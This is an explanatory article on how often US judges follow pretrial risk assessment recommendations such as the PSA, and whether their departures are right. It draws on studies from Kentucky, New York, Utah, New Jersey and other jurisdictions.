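# How often judges follow pretrial risk assessment recommendations, and whether their departures are right

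## How a risk score becomes a recommendation to a judge

Pretrial risk assessment uses an arrested person's record to estimate how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. In many American courts, the judge who sets bail receives this estimate as a score, usually with a recommended decision, and is free to ignore both. Dozens of jurisdictions use one prominent instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Supporters hope that better predictions will let judges release more people without increasing missed hearings or new crime. But even an accurate score can help only if it improves judges' decisions.

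### From booking to the bail decision

A judge makes the decision at the first appearance, a short hearing or phone call soon after the arrest. The defendant has not yet been convicted of the charge, and the usual view is that jail before trial needs a strong justification. The judge mainly weighs two risks, failure to appear in court (FTA) and new criminal activity (NCA). Most studies measure NCA by a new arrest. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both risks, while New York's statute covers only FTA, according to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

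When a man was arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the late 2010s, officers booked him into the jail. Employees of the court clerk's office then searched online record systems, computed his PSA scores and printed a sheet with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history behind them. The sheet went to the lawyers on both sides and to a court commissioner, the judicial officer who handled these hearings, except in the half of cases where a randomized trial then under way withheld it. The commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defense lawyer could add how long the man had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, and the prosecutor could add details about the arrest or his record. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which released him on a signed promise to return with no money paid, and cash bail, which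 released him only after a deposit with the court. Either could come with conditions such as regular check-ins.

In Kentucky much of this happens by telephone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how it worked between 2011 and 2013. A pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant in jail, calculated a risk score and called a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls that the state had put online by 2019. In these calls, the officer gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident from the police report.

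In four Utah counties, judges decided without even a call. They logged into an online system, read the charges and the officer's sworn statement of a paragraph or two, perhaps looked up the person's history, and entered a decision. Nobody argued for either side. Judges could order release on recognizance (only a promise to return), low cash bail, high cash bail, or remand (jail without the option of bail).

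Some defendants in Kentucky no longer reach a judge at this stage. Since January 2017, according to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, staff must release people with low or moderate risk scores who are charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors and meet the protocol's criteria. Staff call a judge only about the rest. The cases in which a Kentucky judge can follow or reject a recommendation therefore no longer include the easiest ones to release.

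A judge's order also does not always determine whether a defendant is released. A defendant given a signature bond may stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold, and one given cash bail may pay it and go home the same day.

### The PSA and the Decision-Making Framework

The PSA is a points system simple enough to score by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids this to avoid human error. It uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven items from the defendant's criminal and court history. It does not use race or sex. The factors are used to calculate three separate totals. The weights below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The table puts misdemeanor and felony convictions on one line, although they count as two factors.

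| Factor | Points toward FTA | Points toward NCA | Points toward violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 for a misdemeanor, 1 for a felony | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
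| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Software converts the FTA total (at most 7) and the NCA total (at most 13) each into a score from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. A total of four or more points in the last column triggers a flag for new violent criminal activity.

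Suppose the man in Dane County is 24 and charged with shoplifting. He has another case pending, one old misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year, and he has never served a sentence. He gets 1 FTA point for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and those 4 points convert to a score of 4. He gets 3 NCA points for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and those 5 points also convert to a score of 4. He has 2 points toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

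His two scores of four rank him against other defendants, but they don't determine what a court should do with him. In Dane County, a set of local rules called the Decision-Making Framework (DMF) turned the scores into a recommendation. Besides the scores, the framework was based on community policies and values, the requirements of state law, and the county's resources, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). The PSA is the same everywhere, but according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, every court system has to write its own local rules, now called a Release Conditions Matrix, before it starts using the scores.

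Dane County's bail rule recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*). It also automatically recommended cash bail for anyone who had the violence flag, faced one of several serious violent charges, or had been extradited from elsewhere. Our shoplifter scored 4 on both, so the recommendation is a signature bond. If he were 22 instead of 24, his NCA total would be 7 instead of 5, which would raise his NCA score from 4 to 5 and change the recommendation to cash bail.

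### Same points, different advice: Kentucky

Kentucky shows the difference between a score and a recommendation more clearly, because it used scores for years before it added recommendations. From 2006 until July 2013, when it switched to the PSA, the state used its own checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment (KPRA). In the version used from March 2011, an officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level over the phone but not the points, so a defendant with 6 points and one with 13 were both presented simply as moderate risk.

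Being charged while another case was pending added by far the most points (7). Unlike the PSA, the KPRA also used information from the interview. Defendants got 2 points if they had not lived at a verified local address for at least a year, and 1 if they had no verified means of support. The shoplifter would get 7 points for his pending case, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for the misdemeanor, for a total of 11, which is moderate risk. If the officer could confirm neither his address nor his job, he would have 14, which is high risk.

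Until June 2011, the risk level came with no recommendation. A new state law, House Bill 463, then added a recommendation of release without money bail for low and moderate risk, but none for high risk. The checklist and its cut-offs stayed the same. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk, which is stronger than a recommendation. But the court determines the risk, considering the assessment along with other statutory factors. Albright reports that in practice a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

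The legislature's choice of cut-off was a policy decision, and it differed greatly from what judges had been doing. About 90% of cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk, so under the law they came with a recommendation of release without money. Judges had previously granted that in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4, but the actual one covered scores below 14. With a cut-off of 2, the recommendations would have been stricter than existing practice. Any of these three cut-offs could be used with the same checklist and the same predictions. Lawmakers can also make the recommendation depend on more than the risk level. A bill drafted in the Kentucky Legislature (2025) would let judges add non-financial conditions for some low-risk defendants, depending on the charge.

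A judge who departs from a recommendation may think the prediction is wrong for that defendant, or may accept the prediction but disagree with the legislature about how much risk is tolerable. The record of the decision doesn't show which reason the judge had.

### Agreeing with a score and relying on it

A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override, or departure. An override is lenient if the decision is milder than the recommendation (a signature bond instead of the recommended cash bond) and harsh if it is stricter. Under Kentucky's 2011 law, only harsh overrides were possible because the only possible recommendation was release without money bail.

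Adherence is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, for whatever reason. Reliance is how much seeing the score or the recommendation changes a decision.

Suppose the framework recommends a signature bond for 80 of 100 defendants and cash bail for the other 20. The judge never sees a score and decides from the police report and the lawyers' remarks. She gives a signature bond to 70 of the 80 and cash bail to 10 of the 20. Her adherence is 80%, with ten harsh departures and ten lenient ones, but her reliance is zero. A judge who gave everyone a signature bond would also have 80% adherence, and one who gave signature bonds to 80 defendants chosen at random would match the recommendation about 68% of the time.

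The opposite pattern occurs in real courts. In the Utah counties a randomized trial gave judges the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others, nearly 10,000 first arrests in all. Imai and colleagues sort the decisions by whether the judge, and the recommendation, favored release on recognizance. From their figures it follows that judges who had not seen the recommendation matched it in about 42% of cases, and judges who had seen it in about 48%. The Utah judges were much harsher than the advice and disagreed with it more often than not. Yet seeing it apparently moved some of their decisions, which is more than the judge with the broken printer can say for her 80%. (The six points are a net figure. If the sheet also pushed some judges away from the advice, it changed more decisions than that.)

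Evaluating pretrial recommendations requires answering three separate questions. The first is how often judges depart from them, which court records can show if they include both the recommendation and the decision. The second is what the recommendations change, which requires a comparison with similar cases that judges decided without them. The third is whether the departures are correct. A departure is correct if a person released against the recommendation stayed out of trouble, or if a person detained against it would have gotten into trouble if released. This third question is the hardest, and it would remain hard even with perfect records.

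### What nobody can observe about a detained defendant

For simplicity, we assume that none of the 100 defendants can pay cash bail if a judge sets it. Some months later, the court's records might look like this.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | People | Missed court or rearrested | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Released | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Cash bail | Released (lenient override) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
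| Signature bond | Detained (harsh override) | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Cash bail | Detained | 10 | unknown | unknown |

Six of the ten people who received lenient overrides neither missed court nor were rearrested, so the judge was right about them. The other four did miss court or were rearrested, which makes their releases false negatives. We can't tell how many of the ten harsh overrides were right, because we don't know how those people would have behaved if released. If all ten would have behaved well, every one of those overrides was a false positive, a restrictive decision for someone who posed no problem. If all ten would have offended, the judge was right every time. Between 6 and 16 of her twenty departures were therefore correct, and the records are equally consistent with her doing clearly better than the advice or much worse.

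This is the selective labels problem, in which the human decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it using bail as an example. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it at a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no records when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, because those loans were never made.

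The outcomes of the 70 people the judge released in line with the advice are not a reliable guide to what the ten she detained against it would have done. Of the 70, 20% missed court or were rearrested, but the judge did not choose the ten at random. She may have read something in the police report that the score doesn't capture, in which case 20% is too low for them, or she may have reacted to something irrelevant, in which case it could be about right or even too high. Relying on the detained defendants' own records would be worse. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a detained defendant's file shows perfect attendance whatever that person would have done outside, because someone in jail cannot skip a hearing. Methods exist for filling in the missing outcomes, but all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

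Cash bail adds a further complication because some people pay it and are released. Their behavior after release is recorded, but they had money at stake. Judging whether the cash requirement was a mistake would require knowing what the same people would have done if released on a signature alone.

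## How often judges depart from recommendations, from court records

Researchers can count departures from court records alone, but the published rates differ widely. In New York City, for example, judges rejected 17% of release recommendations in misdemeanor cases and 70% in violent felony cases. Rates from different places are hard to compare because they depend on how officials wrote the recommendations and how researchers coded the decisions.

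### A county where most departures were lenient

*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 jail admissions in 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the PSA. In each case pretrial services staff recommended release or detention, and a judge then decided.

| Staff recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained |
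|---|---|---|
| Release (1,867) | 1,515 | 352 |
| Detention (6,619) | 3,635 | 2,984 |

Judges departed from the recommendation in 47% of cases. In 91% of these 3,987 departures, the judge was more lenient than recommended. Staff recommended detention for 78% of defendants, but judges detained 39%. Earlier research had mostly found judges to be stricter than the recommendations.

An adherence rate of 53% is not far above chance. If the judges had chosen the same number of people to release at random, they would have matched the recommendation in 44% of cases. They clearly weren't choosing at random, since they detained 45% of the people staff wanted detained and 19% of those staff wanted released. They may have given weight to the recommendations, or they and the staff may have read the same criminal records and reached similar conclusions.

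Agreement was weakest for people with fairly low scores. Judges followed the advice for 53% of people with an FTA score of 1, 45% of those with a 2, and 70% of those with a 6. At a score of 2, staff recommended detaining 77% of people, and judges detained 30%. Even at a score of 1, the best possible, staff recommended detention slightly more often than release. (The article's results by charge severity are best ignored, because two of its tables swap the numbers of felonies and misdemeanors.)

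Judges followed the recommendation at nearly the same rate for white defendants (54%) and defendants of color (53%), but the recommendations and the outcomes differed by race. Staff recommended detention for 66% of white defendants and 80% of defendants of color, and judges released 72% of white defendants and 59% of defendants of color.

The closest comparison among the earlier studies that Bechtel and colleagues review is by Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022), who studied a large southeastern county using Virginia's pretrial instrument. Judges there agreed with the recommendation in less than half of cases. When they departed from it, they were often harsher and often added financial conditions, and the length of detention in the county fell little. Bechtel and colleagues also cite a survey of 171 judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 places that used the PSA, in which 80% of the judges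 said that it "always" or "often" informed their release decisions. That is compatible with frequent departures, because a judge can consider a score and still reject the recommendation.

### Judges who turned down advice to release

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a federal judge hearing a challenge to the county's cash bail system found that local judges rejected pretrial services' recommendations for release as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the system violated due process. The 66% figure counts only cases in which staff recommended release, so the comparable figure for the southeastern county is 19% (352 of 1,867), not 47%.

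The largest recent count comes from New York City. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023 with the recommendations of the city's own tool. The tool gives each person 0 to 25 points, and more points mean a better chance of returning to court, the reverse of the PSA. It recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people and something stricter for 9%. For the few others, the recommendation was to "consider all options". No decision can conflict with that advice, so the adherence rates exclude those cases.

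*Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin, 2019) examined 5,695 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that opened and closed between July 2017 and March 2019. Judges followed the PSA recommendation about three-quarters of the time (74.8% in one table, 76.0% by the counts in others). By those counts, two-thirds of the departures were harsher than recommended. Adherence rose over the period, reaching 81% in the last quarter of 2018.

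The table below shows departures from advice to release separately from departures from stricter advice. "Advice to release" means release without supervision in New York and Bernalillo County, and any release in the southeastern county. The last column covers advice to detain in the southeastern county, advice against release on recognizance in New York, and Bernalillo's top category, "detain or release with maximum conditions".

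| Place, years and cases | What counted as stricter than release | Judge stricter than advice to release | Judge milder than restrictive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern county, 2017–18, all charges | Detention | 19% | 55% |
| Bernalillo County, 2017–19, felonies | Supervision or bond | 25% | 7% |
| New York City, 2021–23, misdemeanors | Supervision, bail or jail | 17% | 25% |
| New York City, 2021–23, nonviolent felonies | Supervision, bail or jail | 49% | 11% |
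| New York City, 2021–23, violent felonies | Supervision, bail or jail | 70% | 4% |

New York law lets judges set bail only to secure a person's return to court, not to protect the public. Goh and colleagues report that people charged with violent felonies return at least as reliably as others. In an earlier validation study, 96% of released people with the full 25 points attended every court date. Yet judges granted release on recognizance in only 39% of cases where someone with that score faced a violent felony charge. Goh and colleagues argue that judges overrate old warrants, past convictions and unstable housing, which the score already takes into account. That may be right, but the same statute tells judges to consider things the tool leaves out, such as a history of using firearms, and some judges may be thinking about public safety whether or not the law allows it.

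In violent felony cases where the assessment recommended release, judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. The 17-point gap between white and Black defendants shrank to 9 points after Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and other differences. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed around 40%.

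Individual judges vary at least as much. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area explained part of this variation, but half of it was unrelated to any characteristic of the judges that the researchers could observe.

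New Jersey uses the PSA statewide, but its outcome figures don't include how often judges followed the recommendations. New Jersey Courts counted 54,633 assessments in 2024, and each year it checks whether people with higher scores are rearrested more often. The available evidence on departures comes from researchers who watched hearings. Rengifo, Flores and Jackson (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, observed 372 hearings in two courts. Prosecutors deviated from the guidelines in 16% of them, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. Judges themselves deviated from the state's procedures more often than that. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, watched 330 detention hearings in a single courtroom and found that departures were common. Most defendants were jailed or placed under the strictest monitoring, including some with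 low scores. But these were all cases in which a prosecutor had asked for detention, because detention hearings take place only after such a request.

### The same decisions under different thresholds

The departure rate depends heavily on where officials set the cut-off for recommending release. Bechtel and colleagues report how many people judges released and detained at each NCA score. If the southeastern county had based its recommendations on that score alone, the same decisions would give a different departure rate at each cut-off.

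| Scores with advice to release | Harsh departures | Lenient departures | Departures, share of all cases | Harsh departures, share of release recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 231 | 3,758 | 47% | 14% |
| 1 to 3 | 1,088 | 1,547 | 31% | 23% |
| 1 to 5 | 3,079 | 104 | 38% | 38% |

Moving the cut-off from 1 to 3 lowers the departure rate from 47% to 31%. Moving it on to 5 raises the rate again but reverses the direction. Under the strictest rule the judges look soft, with 94% of their departures lenient, and under the loosest rule they look harsh, with 97% of their departures going the other way. Someone who counted only rejected release recommendations, as the federal judge did in Harris County, would report 14% under one rule and 38% under another. Yet every defendant in the table got the same decision throughout. (In a real court, some judges would presumably respond to the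 new advice. The calculation assumes that none do.)

If the advice is to release a share *r* of defendants and judges release a share *d*, judges must depart from the advice in at least |*r* − *d*| of cases, even if both rank defendants in the same order of risk. In the southeastern county, staff recommended releasing 22% of defendants and judges released 61%, so judges had to depart from at least 39% of recommendations. They departed from 47%. Only the other 8 points reflect disagreement about which people to release rather than how many.

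The same arithmetic explains much of New York's 70% departure rate. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 79% of violent felony cases, and judges granted it in 25%. Judges who agreed perfectly with the tool about who was most likely to return to court, but released only 25% of defendants, would still have rejected 68% of the release recommendations. The 70% therefore shows that New York judges wanted far fewer releases than the tool's designers did, but it is almost no evidence of whether the judges could identify who would miss court.

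### Conditions, timing and changes by staff

Departure rates also depend on whether researchers count release with extra conditions as following advice to release. The 70% departure rate in the New York violent felony cases consists of 41% in which judges set bail or ordered jail and 29% in which they ordered supervised release. If supervised release counted as following the advice, the rate would be 41%.

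The effect is even larger in Bernalillo County, where the recommendation was release without supervision in 1,517 cases and judges did something stricter in 374 of them. In 338 of the 374, they only added pretrial supervision. Treating supervision as a form of release would cut the departure rate for this group from 25% to about 2%. For people recommended for release under supervision, however, Ferguson and colleagues counted any of the county's four levels of supervision as a match for any other, even though the levels differed in how often people had to report and whether they wore electronic monitors. They would have found more departures with a stricter standard.

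The recommendation itself is sometimes unclear. In the most serious cases, New Jersey's pretrial staff used to recommend detention or, alternatively, release on stringent conditions. According to the 2017 court decision *State of New Jersey vs. C.W.*, the state's court administration dropped this two-part wording in March of that year and explained that it had meant detention all along. Release on stringent conditions would therefore count as following the recommendation under the original wording, but as a departure under the administration's explanation. Bernalillo County's top category had much the same wording, and Ferguson and colleagues counted release with supervision as following it.

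The measured departure rate also depends on which stage of the case a study codes. According to the research organization MDRC, New Jersey uses the PSA twice, first when a police officer decides whether to book someone into jail and again when a judge sets release conditions. If the prosecutor then asks for detention, a hearing usually follows within five to seven days. Suppose the recommendation was release, and the person is held for those days and then released. A study that codes the initial decision to hold them finds a departure, while one that codes the final decision to release them finds agreement.

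Ferguson and colleagues left out 697 cases in which prosecutors had asked for detention, because the first judge set no conditions in those cases. Including them could have put adherence anywhere from 68%, if judges departed from the recommendation in all of them, to 79%, if they departed in none. The study also left out everyone who stayed in jail until their case ended, so it is least informative about the harshest decisions.

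Finally, officers in some places can override the tool, so the recommendation that reaches the judge may differ from what the score and the local rules produced. Bechtel and colleagues mention in a footnote that the southeastern county's release matrix, the grid that turns PSA scores into conditions, never recommends detention. Staff could add that recommendation, and they did so for 78% of defendants. The 47% departure rate therefore measures disagreement with the staff. Measured against the matrix, none of the 3,635 lenient departures would count, because they were releases. All 3,336 detentions would count as harsh departures, including the 2,984 that staff had recommended, and the departure rate would be 39%.

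Written rules can have a similar effect without staff discretion. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff compute the PSA and then check whether the charge is murder or one of several others that carry a presumption of detention. A judge who detains a murder defendant with a low score therefore departs from the score without departing from the rules that produce the recommendation.

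### Outcomes after a departure

Two of these studies report what happened to the people in each group. Taken at face value, their figures support opposite conclusions about whether the departures were wise.

Lenient departures look like mistakes in the southeastern county. Among people whose cases had finished, police rearrested 17% of those released against the advice and 7% of those released in line with it. But lenient departures look wise in Bernalillo County, where people who received milder conditions than recommended had the lowest rate of new charges, at 12%, compared with 17% where judges followed the advice and 21% where they were stricter.

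The groups differed from the start. In the southeastern county, staff considered the people released in line with their advice safe to release, and wanted those released against it in jail. Once Bechtel and colleagues adjusted for PSA scores, age, sex and race, following the advice had no significant association with rearrest or missed court dates. Ferguson and colleagues made no such adjustment. They concluded that closer adherence would probably reduce failures, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that people treated more mildly than advised did best. Judges may have been good at spotting defendants who needed less supervision. Or most of those defendants may have been low-risk, since the milder departures were most common among people recommended for the lightest level of supervision. Neither comparison includes anyone who stayed in jail.

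Anwar and colleagues compared judges' whole caseloads. Judges with high rates of following release recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges with low rates, yet defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. This suggests that many overrides of release recommendations prevented no crime, if the two groups of judges received similar defendants.

How often judges follow recommendations doesn't show whether the recommendations influenced them. Goh and colleagues cannot tell whether New York's judges considered the recommendations at all. In a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, find that judges often override the advice and that introducing it has had at most modest effects on their decisions. But a high override rate doesn't by itself prove a small effect, as the Utah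 trial showed. Judges in the Dane County trial followed the PSA recommendation about 70% of the time when they received it, but that alone doesn't show that the recommendation changed any decisions.

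## Kentucky's 2011 bail law and how its effect faded

Kentucky's records can be used to compare the same courts before and after House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. Judges immediately began releasing many more people without money bail. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

### What the law asked of judges

Kentucky's jail and prison populations grew during the 2000s until they put a heavy strain on the state budget, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) for the American Constitution Society. Supporters of the bill presented risk assessment as a way to reverse this growth.

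The law required judges to consider the risk assessment, though Albright estimates that they had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The larger change was that the law recommended how to release low- and moderate-risk defendants. Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a low-risk defendant is released either on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which requires him to pay a set sum only if he breaks its terms. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same release, but the judge must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring.

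Judges had to give only a few words of explanation to override a recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how they used the scores and that they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

The same article describes the case of Demontez Campbell, whom police in Hardin County arrested for third-degree burglary in about 2018, after what he called a domestic dispute at his own house. He was 29, with theft and drug charges on his record but nothing violent, and the assessment rated him a moderate risk. The judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell worked at a Subway and couldn't pay it. After six months in jail he pleaded guilty and got five years of probation.

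Under the 2011 law, Campbell's moderate rating favored release without money bail, so the judge departed from the advice by setting bail at $15,000. The Intercept instead treats the bail as a consequence of the rating. It also says that his lack of a local address raised the rating, which is doubtful because Kentucky was by then using the PSA, and the PSA doesn't count addresses. The lack of a local address may well have influenced the judge directly, since the authorities considered Campbell a flight risk.

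### A large change in bail and a small change in release

The main study of the law is *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University. She analyzed records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases using an interrupted time series, a method of tracking an outcome over a long period and checking for a break at the date of a reform. The method assumes that the outcome would have continued along its earlier path without the reform.

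The share of defendants released without posting money rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. The share who got out of jail before trial changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac report that it rose from 63% to 67% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%.

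Most of the people who no longer had to pay would apparently have paid and gone home anyway. At least 13 in every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants were newly excused from money bail, but only 4 more in every 100 got out. So for roughly nine of those 13, the law saved them or their families the money without changing where they slept. (This is a rough calculation. If judges also raised the bail of other defendants, more of the 13 may have owed their release to the law, with the gain offset by people who could no longer pay.)

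This pattern has a plausible explanation. If judges already thought a defendant was safe to release, they could set a low bail that the person could probably afford. They would also find the new advice easiest to accept in these cases. They would resist it most for people whose bail they had set too high to pay, and the law needed to affect those people to reduce the jail population.

Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law. Some increase is almost inevitable when courts release more people. People who would previously have paid bail, a larger group than those newly released, may also have contributed because they no longer had a deposit to lose. Neither explanation implies that judges chose the wrong people to release, but the increase is evidence against the hope that Kentucky could release more people without more missed court dates or pretrial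 crime.

Stevenson told The Intercept that there is "probably not a lot of low-hanging fruit" for states that want less incarceration without more crime. Kentucky's experience only partly tests that conclusion, because risk assessment was supposed to let courts safely release people with low scores, and many Kentucky judges still required money bail from them.

Judges differed widely in Stevenson and Doleac's data. Some granted release without money to more than 70% of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, rejecting the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. With a few exceptions at either end, judges' rates were spread continuously between these extremes, so the low average was not caused by just a few judges who rarely followed the recommendation.

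### The return to earlier habits

"Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. How far back they went depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Change soon after the law | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail, all defendants | Up 13 points | More than half of the increase gone by early 2016 |
| Any release before trial, low and moderate risk | Up 4 points, from 63% to 67% | Below its level before the law within a couple of years |

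In 2016, more defendants were still getting release without money than before the law, but a smaller share of the low- and moderate-risk group was getting out. Both rows can be true only if the people who still had to pay were paying less often than before. Judges may have been setting higher amounts for them, or they may have been poorer or facing more serious charges than the people who had to pay in 2010.

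Later evidence also suggests some of the change in bail lasted. Just before the law, 68% of cases in Albright's data resulted in money bail or outright detention at the first decision. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* later put the share of cases subject to money bail at nearly 60%. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap of about eight points is only a rough indication of how much of the change lasted. Ashley Spalding, the center's research director, said the assessment "is often disregarded".

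Kentucky switched from the KPRA to the PSA in July 2013, while the law's effect was fading. It was the first state to pilot the PSA, which gave judges separate scores for missing court and for new arrests instead of a single risk level. The law's instruction to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail remained in the statute.

According to The Intercept, the switch from the state's own checklist had no effect on how many people Kentucky released or on racial disparities. If judges had been rejecting the advice because they thought the KPRA predicted badly, some might have followed a tool with a national reputation, but evidently they didn't. But the two tools rely on much of the same information, chiefly the criminal record and past missed court dates, and may have ranked most defendants in the same order, which would have given judges little new to respond to.

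Nobody has established why the effect faded. The lack of any penalty for departing from the advice probably made it easier for judges to follow it less, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections push Kentucky's judges toward harsher decisions. But judges already faced elections and no penalties in the summer of 2011, when they followed the advice more often, so something else must explain the timing. Perhaps the attention that comes with a new law wore off, or perhaps each judge eventually released someone who did something alarming. Either would produce a gradual decline, but so would many other things.

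### What the timing can establish

The sudden rise in June 2011 is good evidence that the law changed judges' decisions. It came when the law took effect, and it was too large to be the continuation of a slow trend. In Albright's data, release without money bail jumped for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar jump for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. A general shift toward leniency would have increased release in both groups.

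It is much harder to say which part of the law was responsible, because House Bill 463 had about 150 pages and 110 sections, several of which affected who was in jail or how they could get out.

The law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, although officers kept some discretion. This took many of the mildest cases away from bail judges, which lowers the release rate even if judges decide cases as before. Suppose police used to arrest 100 people, 20 of them for trivial offenses, and judges released 18 of those 20 and 45 of the other 80, or 63% overall. If police stop arresting the 20, judges who decide the same way will release 45 of 80 people, or 56%. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore understate the law's effect on judges' decisions. The loss of mild cases could also explain some of the later fall in releases if officers took a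 few years to adopt citations fully.

Other provisions work in the opposite direction. One section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes requires judges to release people without money bail if they are charged with drug offenses that would normally lead to probation, unless the judge finds a flight risk or a danger and documents the reasons. Because that rule depends on the charge instead of the risk level, it could have produced some of the 13-point increase without any judge considering a score. The law also gave defendants credit toward their bail for time spent in jail. This would help release people who couldn't pay at first, so it may account for part of the 4-point increase in release.

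Pretrial services changed the checklist on March 18, 2011, less than three months before the law took effect. It dropped one question, changed the points for seven others, and raised the minimum score for high risk from 13 to 14. The shoplifter from earlier, who had no confirmed address or job, scored 14 under the new version, which was high risk. Under the old version he would have scored 12, which was moderate risk, if a friend had agreed to come to court with him. Anyone who compares moderate-risk defendants in 2010 and 2012 is therefore comparing somewhat different groups of people.

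Albright dealt with several of these problems by starting the data on March 18, leaving out the offenses that the law moved from arrest to citation, and using high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The recommendation still had a substantial effect of its own, increasing release without money by 30–40% for people near the cut-off. However, the study covers a short period, with less than three months of data from before the law, compared with years in Stevenson's study. The data stop at the end of June 2013 because the PSA then replaced the KPRA.

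The fading is less certain than the initial jump because Albright's comparison with high-risk defendants covers only about two of the four and a half years between the law and the beginning of 2016. The only evidence for the remaining years is the statewide trend, and a statewide rate can fall because judges changed back, because new judges replaced them, or because police arrested a different mix of people. Stevenson's description of judges returning to their old ways is the simplest, though not the only, explanation for a decline that began soon after a sudden rise.

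Extending the series to the present wouldn't settle the matter either, because pretrial staff have released many of the easiest cases without a judge since 2017. Their authority now extends beyond misdemeanors to certain Class D felonies, the least serious kind, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*. Since those cases no longer reach a judge, one who rejects most recommendations in 2026 might be just as lenient as one who followed most of them in 2012.

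### Smaller gains for Black defendants

Racial disparities grew in Kentucky, although a common recommendation should in principle reduce them by giving the same advice for everyone with the same score. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones.

Stevenson, commenting on this finding for The Intercept, said that judges took moderate risk to mean low risk for white defendants but "a signal of higher risk" for Black defendants. On this explanation, the same judge treats two people with the same label differently because of race. Albright raised this possibility in 2019, but also raised another, that the judges who see most of the state's Black defendants changed less than other judges.

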